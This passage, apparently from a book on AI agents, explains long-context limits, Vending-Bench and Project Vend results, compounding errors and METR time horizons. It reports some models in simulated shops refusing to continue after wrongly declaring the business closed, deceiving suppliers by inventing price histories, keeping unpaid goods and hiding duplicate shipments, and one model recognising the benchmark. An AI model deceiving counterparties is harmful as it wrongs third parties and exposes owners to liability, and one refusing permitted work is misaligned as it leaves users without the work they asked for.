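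A model may use a long text badly even if all of it fits in the context window. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, told Amodei that people notice worse results when contexts get very long. Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter texts than they later let it accept. Irrelevant material probably makes the problem worse, since the model may have to find one changed delivery date among hundreds of old stock reports.

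Even a model that uses its context well doesn't learn permanently from it. Training sets the model's parameters, which normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything the model works out during a session is lost unless the scaffold saves it, usually as notes or a summary that replaces the older part of the conversation.

Whoever writes a summary has to choose what to keep before knowing what will matter. Patel has described how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an improvement the two of them had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. Repeated summaries make such losses likely. If an agent summarises its work every half hour and each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has a 44% chance of surviving an eight-hour day (0.95¹⁶).

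### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), they tested whether models could stay on course through a long series of easy decisions. A shop suits this test because a seller's decisions have lasting effects on stock and cash, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It searches for products, emails wholesalers, places orders and waits a few days for delivery. Then it tells a second agent, which stands in for a worker on site, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Customers buy less when prices are too high, and sales also depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week.

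In most runs the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It could save anything else in a scratchpad or two kinds of database, with no limit on space. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task without preparation for five hours.

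| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

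Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. At its best, it tracked daily sales of each product and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human missed. Even then it managed its stock poorly. It often ordered more goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and its most valuable run ended with no more cash than it started with.

o3-mini was the reasoning model among the leaders. It made money in four runs out of five and Sonnet in three, so it may have been slightly steadier, but it earned less than half as much on average. It also had long periods in which it did little except wait for the next day.

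### How the runs broke down

Most of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived. Sometimes they came later in the day, so the second agent reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. The models treated the error as a crisis, when a person would have checked again in the afternoon.

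In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Sonnet also misread the rules as ending the business after ten days without sales, and it announced that it was closing down. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. It refused every further prompt to continue on the grounds that the business no longer existed, although it still had most of its money.

Other models failed differently after similar errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for a delivery only once, before the goods arrived, then accused the supplier of keeping its money and demanded $30,926.50 within one second. o3-mini began describing its next action instead of calling the tool, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. A model may be more likely to keep making mistakes of the same kind once its history is full of them.

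A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread an old delivery email, found that the date was later than its attempt to restock, and resumed selling.

### A full memory was not the main cause

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not fully explain these failures. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day on which a model's context window filled up and the average day on which it stopped selling.

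That correlation is weak evidence because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. But the higher figure doesn't prove the opposite, because a model that sends many messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and reach the 2,000-message limit in fewer days.

The details of the runs support the paper's conclusion better. On average, Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling well before their memories were full, while Sonnet kept selling for about 50 days after its memory filled. The 30,000-token limit was far below the 100,000 or more tokens that the models could accept. The agent's usual mistake was misjudging whether an order had arrived, not forgetting that it had placed one.

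A second experiment varied how much history GPT-4o mini could see. It did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000, and agents with more memory generally did worse than those with less. Five noisy runs per setting are too few to measure the size of the effect, but doubling the memory clearly didn't solve the problem.

### Notes, workspaces and written procedures

Saving information helps only if the agent later finds and uses it. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, covering sales, stock and whether the day had gone well, but never read the summaries. The human used the same scratchpad for details such as account numbers and suppliers' email addresses. Agents with smaller windows didn't make noticeably more use of the memory tools, so the models weren't adjusting to how much they would forget.

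Developers now give agents more organised ways to store their work. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes combining a persistent workspace with reusable skills. A workspace is a lasting set of files, applications and logs that lets an agent stop and later resume from the actual state of the work. A skill is a saved procedure that gives the steps in order, the checks along the way and what to do when something fails.

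For a shop, the workspace might include a stock ledger that updates automatically, and one skill might be restocking only after an email confirms that the goods are in storage. That rule would have prevented the most common error in Vending-Bench. But someone has to discover the rule and write it down, and a procedure can't cover every situation. Zhang and colleagues still list memory and long tasks among the open problems.

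### Claude runs a real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a shop with real customers. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), in the first phase Claude could research suppliers, respond to requests, set prices and manage stock, but the shop was not profitable. Claude's mistakes and exploitable discounts added up.

Discounts could do this even if each one looked reasonable. If a shop buys a drink for $2 and sells it for $2.50, a 20% discount removes the entire profit. An agent that considers each request separately may never notice that it is giving most customers a discount. To notice, it has to keep a running account of the business and check each new decision against it.

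The shop did better in the second phase of Project Vend, when the team introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional roles. Because it made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Better tools and procedures could have helped even without a more intelligent model, but the team didn't test that.

The real shops also relied on people for physical work. By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, while Andon Labs staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

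### A year in a harder simulation

Andon Labs has since replaced the original benchmark with one that lasts a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money in the account at the end of the year, so a model can't do well by accumulating stock.

No model came close to collapse on average among the leaders that Andon Labs had tested by late September 2026.

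| Model | Average balance after a year, from $500 (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page also gives a margin for each average, which ranges from 7% to 19% of the score for the top five models. If one of a model's five runs had ended with almost nothing, the margin would be at least roughly a quarter of the average, even if the other four runs had been identical. The best models therefore seem to avoid the kind of breakdown that ruined many runs in early 2025.

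They still earn much less than they could. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's average. That figure was calculated without a person playing the game, so the true gap could be different.

Newer models don't always earn more, and they can earn it dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5 and that all three new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The benchmark scores models only on the money they make, but a real owner could face lawsuits over such behaviour.

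In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, even though it leads Artificial Analysis' factual test in accuracy. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings, explains that the model recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. The problem seems to have been that the model remembered too much about the test and ran the business too cautiously, rather than that its memory was poor.

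Andon Labs is now testing agents that invent and run real businesses. Early examples on the page for its *Make Me a Million-Bench* include a funeral-programme service that made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business that made four sales and lost $177. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence of how the agents will do over a longer period.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

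An agent could run a shop competently for a year and still be no better at it than on the first day. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that this failure to improve was the main reason language models were less useful than their intelligence suggested. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to do jobs for the podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. The tasks were short and involved only text, and he rated the models' work five out of ten.

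Patel complained that the models never improved. A human editor notices what the audience likes, thinks about past mistakes and is much more valuable after six months. With a model, Patel could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes about what went wrong, a method that would not teach anyone to play, however good the notes became.

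Patel found that models learned within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with one, its first few suggestions were bad, but they improved after he replaced a paragraph and explained why. The model lost that understanding when the session ended. He expected summaries to work better in software, where most of the work is already text, than in jobs that depend on taste or experience.

He predicted that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, and expected models to become far more valuable once they could. This is a version of the missing-piece argument, though he thought people would have plenty of warning, because companies release improvements quickly and a flawed early version would come first.

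Patel developed the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were paying an industry of suppliers to build practice environments in which AI models learned to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He thought this would make little sense if developers were about to produce a model that could pick up such skills by itself, as a person does.

### Tasks with other limits

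Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to the essay that learning on the job was very useful, but doubted that the lack of it was what held models back in most tasks. In software engineering, the models of mid-2025 couldn't match a person who had three hours to do the work. Three hours leaves little time to learn on the job, so Greenblatt blamed the models' general confusion and poor skills as agents. He accepted that an inability to learn might be what limited models on Patel's podcast tasks, but thought that fairly simple extra training on those tasks would fix it.

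Greenblatt also saw the difference between human and machine learning as one of degree. People notice whether something went well and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Current models need many more examples to learn the same thing and are worse at judging whether their work succeeded. On this view, learning on the job depends partly on verification, because a model that can't recognise a bad result may learn the wrong lesson from it.

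Another reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site proposed that a model's whole working life could be one very long session, with no summaries. The reader, who had worked on the problem for almost three years, named three obstacles: context windows were much too short, long ones cost too much to use, and adding examples stopped helping after the first few. A larger window would remove only the first obstacle. Someone else objected that developers can't easily train a model to use information from billions of tokens earlier, and that updating the model itself may work better than relying on its context.

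Amodei defended a similar idea in the February interview. He thought that broad training and learning within the context might be enough to produce most of the economic value, and that there was a good chance that models would be able to learn permanently within a year or two. His main example was programming. A new employee may need months to understand a large codebase, but a model can read it into its context, and few of Claude Code's users complained that it lacked experience at their company.

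Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, which most jobs don't have. METR's first trial with experienced developers partly supports him, since even in software the AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. But the trial used models from early 2025, and Amodei's evidence came from the company that sells Claude. Learning within the context looks most promising where the important knowledge already exists as text, and much less promising for things like a video editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy.

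### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He also thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

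One of his reasons was evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, including METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-defined tasks. He was also struck by how quickly models had gone from school competitions to major open problems in mathematics. They did this by persisting with well-defined problems and combining ideas from different fields, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. These reasons had little to do with progress on memory.

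Patel argued that this kind of work is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas an AI developer mainly needs to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Automated researchers could therefore make several years of progress in one, and he expected this to produce models that can learn the way people do.

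He still thought learning on the job mattered. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published later that month, he wrote that missing learning abilities still made models less productive and that models were worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

Patel did change his estimate of how soon the missing ability would arrive. In reply to his 2025 essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had argued that research would accelerate once AI could do the work of the best programmers, and that learning on the job would therefore come years earlier than Patel expected. Patel now makes much the same argument, accepting that a model might help to invent this kind of learning before it has the ability itself. For this to work, progress on research problems with measurable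 results must carry over to jobs where the only feedback is an occasional comment from an employer.

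## A running sum over thousands of steps: compounding errors

An agent with a good memory can still make mistakes, and it has many chances to make them in a long job. If each step builds on the ones before, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Reasoning has helped more with this problem than with missing knowledge or instructions, though long jobs also fail for reasons that have little to do with accumulated mistakes.

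### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model carries out each step of a task correctly with probability p, its step accuracy. Assume that p never changes, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs one. It then completes two steps with probability p × p, and t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the longest task that it completes with probability s, set pᵗ equal to s and take logarithms:

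t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times as long, though a test of single steps might not even detect a gain of less than one percentage point. When accuracy is this high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the achievable length. At lower accuracy, even a large gain adds only a few steps. Improving from 80% to 90% extends the task from about three steps to fewer than seven.

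People often cite this arithmetic as a reason for pessimism. AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. For a model's 50% length to double from 100 steps to 200 and then 400, its step accuracy has to rise from 99.31% to 99.65% and then 99.83%. Scores on short tests would seem to level off even as the model became able to do much longer tasks.

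### A task with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. They designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −7, and the user names them in that order, the correct answers are 12 and 5.

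The researchers first tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without deliberating. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

With a constant step accuracy of 99%, overall accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall to 50%. Qwen3-32B fell to 50% within 15 turns, which requires an average step accuracy of about 95.5% or less, so it must have become less accurate as it went on. Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task did not require the extra knowledge that usually comes with size.

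Accuracy may have declined because the conversation was getting longer, or because the models' own mistakes were leading them to make more. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. As the share of planted errors rose, their accuracy at that turn fell.

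Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. In their explanation, a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Unlike the effect of length, self-conditioning did not shrink in larger models. They also found it in existing tests of agents that shop online or do household tasks in a simulation.

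### What deliberation changed

With deliberation turned on, earlier mistakes no longer made the Qwen3 models less accurate. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. But the set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their previous answers when they reasoned about a new one. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that didn't deliberate, so part of the benefit may come from seeing less of the history. Neither telling those models to check their answers nor prompting them to write out their steps fully solved the problem.

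Deliberation also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues put many words into one turn and looked for the largest number of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column converts this number into an error rate using the formula above.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | Under 4 | More than 1 in 19 |
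| DeepSeek-R1 | Over 100 | Fewer than 1 in 440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason, so the comparison between the two models is unusually direct. Reasoning could therefore partly ease this bottleneck, though it could not reveal an unlisted birthday or a client's unstated wish. Using extra computation to make independent attempts and take a majority vote helped only a little.

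Adding up numbers is much simpler than doing a job, and a short computer program would never make these mistakes. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and may have several good plans. Reasoning also doesn't prevent every repeated mistake. For example, the reasoning model o3-mini got stuck in Vending-Bench.

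Reasoning models can also do worse on a step because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B a starting number and two lists, and asked it to repeatedly multiply the current result by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. With deliberation turned on, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 attempts at the long one.

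In a follow-up experiment, most of this loss came from the longer lists, even though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger loss when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. But when Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, Qwen's error rates returned to about the level of the short task. Splitting a long job can therefore help a lot, provided something can confirm the intermediate result at each split.

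### Time horizons

Most real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do them against the clock. An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

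probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can handle, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the person used for comparison is best imagined as a new hire or a freelancer, because the people METR timed didn't already know the project. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a follow-up on other fields, METR found they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

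When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, it estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours.

The recent figures are rough. Only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. Opus 4.6's horizon drops to about seven hours if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

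### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed an explanation for such a curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by repeating itself. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

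This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate s follows from the half-life:

horizon at s = half-life × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

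Ord thought that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer adjustable number. The fit also suggested that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to recover better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, well above what a constant failure rate would imply.

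METR's estimates for four models give ratios below Ord's prediction, and two of them are far below it.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (prediction) | – | – | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
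| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 10% |

These ratios are less reliable than they look, because METR's curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. To show this, METR (2026) changed the results so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

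In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had lowered most 80% horizons. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR's figures that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about 55 minutes for the 50% horizon and 20 minutes for the 80% horizon, a ratio of 36%. This older model is consistent with Ord's prediction, and the clearest departures come from newer models near the limit of what METR can measure.

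### A failure rate that appears to fall

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

probability of success = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The value of λ sets how long a task a model can manage, and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as Ord had proposed. If k is above 1, the rate rises, and if k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model.

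This persuaded Ord. A formula with an extra adjustable number will always fit at least as well, but it was striking that all the models departed from a constant rate in the same direction. In February he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably didn't have a half-life. He put k at around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The value for agents changed little as models improved, and newer models had longer horizons because they failed at a lower rate throughout the task.

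Hamilton's formula shows how much this matters for two workers with the same 50% horizon.

| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| Success on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on tasks ten times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, a model with a given 50% horizon will be more reliable on very long tasks than a constant rate would predict, but less reliable on short ones. With a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant rate would give a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes, while a falling rate with k at 0.6 gives about 30 seconds.

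The failure rate can fall over the course of a task even when no agent becomes less likely to fail, so a falling rate doesn't by itself show that agents which survive the early part have understood the task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Then 55% of attempts survive the first hour and 42.5% survive two, so 77% of those that survive the first hour also survive the second. The failure rate drops from 45% in the first hour to 23% in the second only because most attempts at hard tasks have already failed.

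Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao has since proved that when a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Hamilton's result therefore describes how success varies across tasks of different lengths, but it doesn't show how the failure rate changes during a task.

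Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated attempts at the same task and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For several leading models, the results pointed to a rising rate, as compounding errors would predict. But that conclusion assumes the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's experiment with the lists shows this assumption can be wrong.

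### Recovering from mistakes

The simple formula treats every mistake as fatal, but a programmer who introduces a bug often finds it ten minutes later. Let r be the probability that an agent notices and repairs an error before it does lasting damage. The probability that a step fails for good is then

(1 − p) × (1 − r)

If a model gets 99% of steps right and corrects 90% of its errors (r = 90%), only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error. The 50% length, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success, then rises from 69 to 693. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would have the same effect.

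Checking can also do harm, as it did when GPT-4 reviewed its answers to school word problems. If the agent also ruins a correct step with probability f, the total becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − r) + p × f

With f at 1%, the 50% length falls to 63 steps, slightly worse than with no checking. When step accuracy is high, almost every step is already correct before checking, so even a small rate of false alarms cancels out the benefit. *The Ineliminable Anchor* therefore recommends that tests of self-correction count the answers it spoils as well as those it repairs.

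How often an agent can recover from errors depends on whether anything reveals them. A programmer can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but a running sum that is off by seven looks like any other number. Some errors, such as an email sent to the wrong customer, can't be undone even when they are obvious.

METR's horizons already reflect any errors the agent repaired during the attempt, so they can't be converted directly into per-step accuracy. An agent that repairs the same share of its errors throughout a task can handle longer tasks, but its failure rate stays constant, so recovery alone doesn't explain a falling rate. The rate falls only if the agent makes fewer errors or gets better at repairing them as it goes on, perhaps because it has learned how the project works.

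### What the horizon measures

When an agent attempts the same task repeatedly in METR's tests, its results are much more consistent than they would be if random slips caused most failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical critique published in October, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all attempts by a model at the same task had the same result in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes people, the figure would be about 60%.

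Compounding errors therefore only partly explain failures on long tasks. Many tasks contain something that a particular model either can or can't do, however often it tries. This fits the results of the Remote Labor Index, where the type of work seemed to matter more than its length.

Nguyen and Fithian also questioned whether equal proportional increases in horizon mean equal progress. METR assumed that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. When Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

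Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better, mostly for models with METR horizons between two and 15 minutes. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially. Their separate estimate of each model's general ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons. So the chart may be a good guide to which models are more capable, even where its units are misleading. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same pace for tasks longer than those in the collection, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours.

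### Why 50% is not enough

METR chose the 50% level because it is the easiest to estimate reliably, not because employers would accept it. Suppose a company gives an agent 20 tasks a week, all at its 50% horizon. About ten will fail, and unless somebody checks all 20, the company won't know which ten. If a project needs five such tasks in a row, the agent completes it only 3% of the time. At a 98% success rate, about two tasks fail every five weeks, and the five-task project succeeds 90% of the time.

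In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warned that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks. Where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, automation may be worthwhile only above a 98% success rate. Doubling the horizon doesn't double automation either. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

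The 98% horizon is also very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 98% horizon would be about 21 minutes with a constant failure rate, two minutes with Hamilton's formula and k at 0.6, and one minute on METR's own curve. These are extrapolations, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. Ord similarly called the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain", and said that much useful work requires 99% reliability.

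More testing could narrow the range, but METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all of them free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

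## Mathematics and AI research in 2026: with and without a reliable check

An agent that succeeds half the time is much more useful if there is a reliable way to check which attempts succeeded. Mathematicians often have one, because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can sometimes verify every step. AI researchers rarely have one when they choose a question or decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. In 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Models of the same generation did much of the engineering in AI research but did badly at open-ended projects.

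### A conjecture about points in the plane

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid so that a knight's move in chess is one unit long raises the count to 288. In larger grids, some distances occur in more directions, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than n.

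Erdős conjectured that for any positive number ε, however small, the number of such pairs in any arrangement of n points stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires a fixed number c above zero and arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+c) such pairs. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

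Unlike a client's brief, the problem is completely stated, and most of the relevant mathematics is in print. It requires a long argument because examples can't settle it. If c is 0.01, n^(1+c) is only 15% larger than n at a million points, so nobody could recognise the faster growth by counting pairs in a few arrangements.

### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and AI models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this inside each block reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach as the matrices get very large.

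| | Exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known before the 2026 result | About 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| True value, proved in 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| Value that many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) reports that OpenAI published a method in October that reaches 9/4, and that outside researchers have since proved again that it works. On 24 November, the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better.

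Proving the first part means giving a method and counting its operations. The second part covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so no amount of testing could establish it. Expert opinion would also have been a poor check, because many researchers expected the answer to be 2, and a grader who relied on their judgement might well have marked 9/4 as wrong.

### What the proof checker contributes

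The November paper states and proves the exponent in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already accepted. The proof must therefore include steps that a human referee might let a long paper skip with "it is easy to see that".

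Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the author says it means. If someone defined the exponent wrongly, the kernel could accept a valid proof of a different theorem. So people still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or interesting.

A reliable check also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

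1 − (1 − 0.01)ᴺ

which is 99.3% for 500 attempts. A perfect checker picks out the correct ones, so nobody has to read the rest. But if the checker also accepted 10% of the wrong attempts, about 50 wrong proofs would pass along with the five correct ones, and only one accepted proof in 11 would be right. Real attempts at the same problem are not independent, so repetition helps less than the formula suggests, but the checker's error rate matters just as much.

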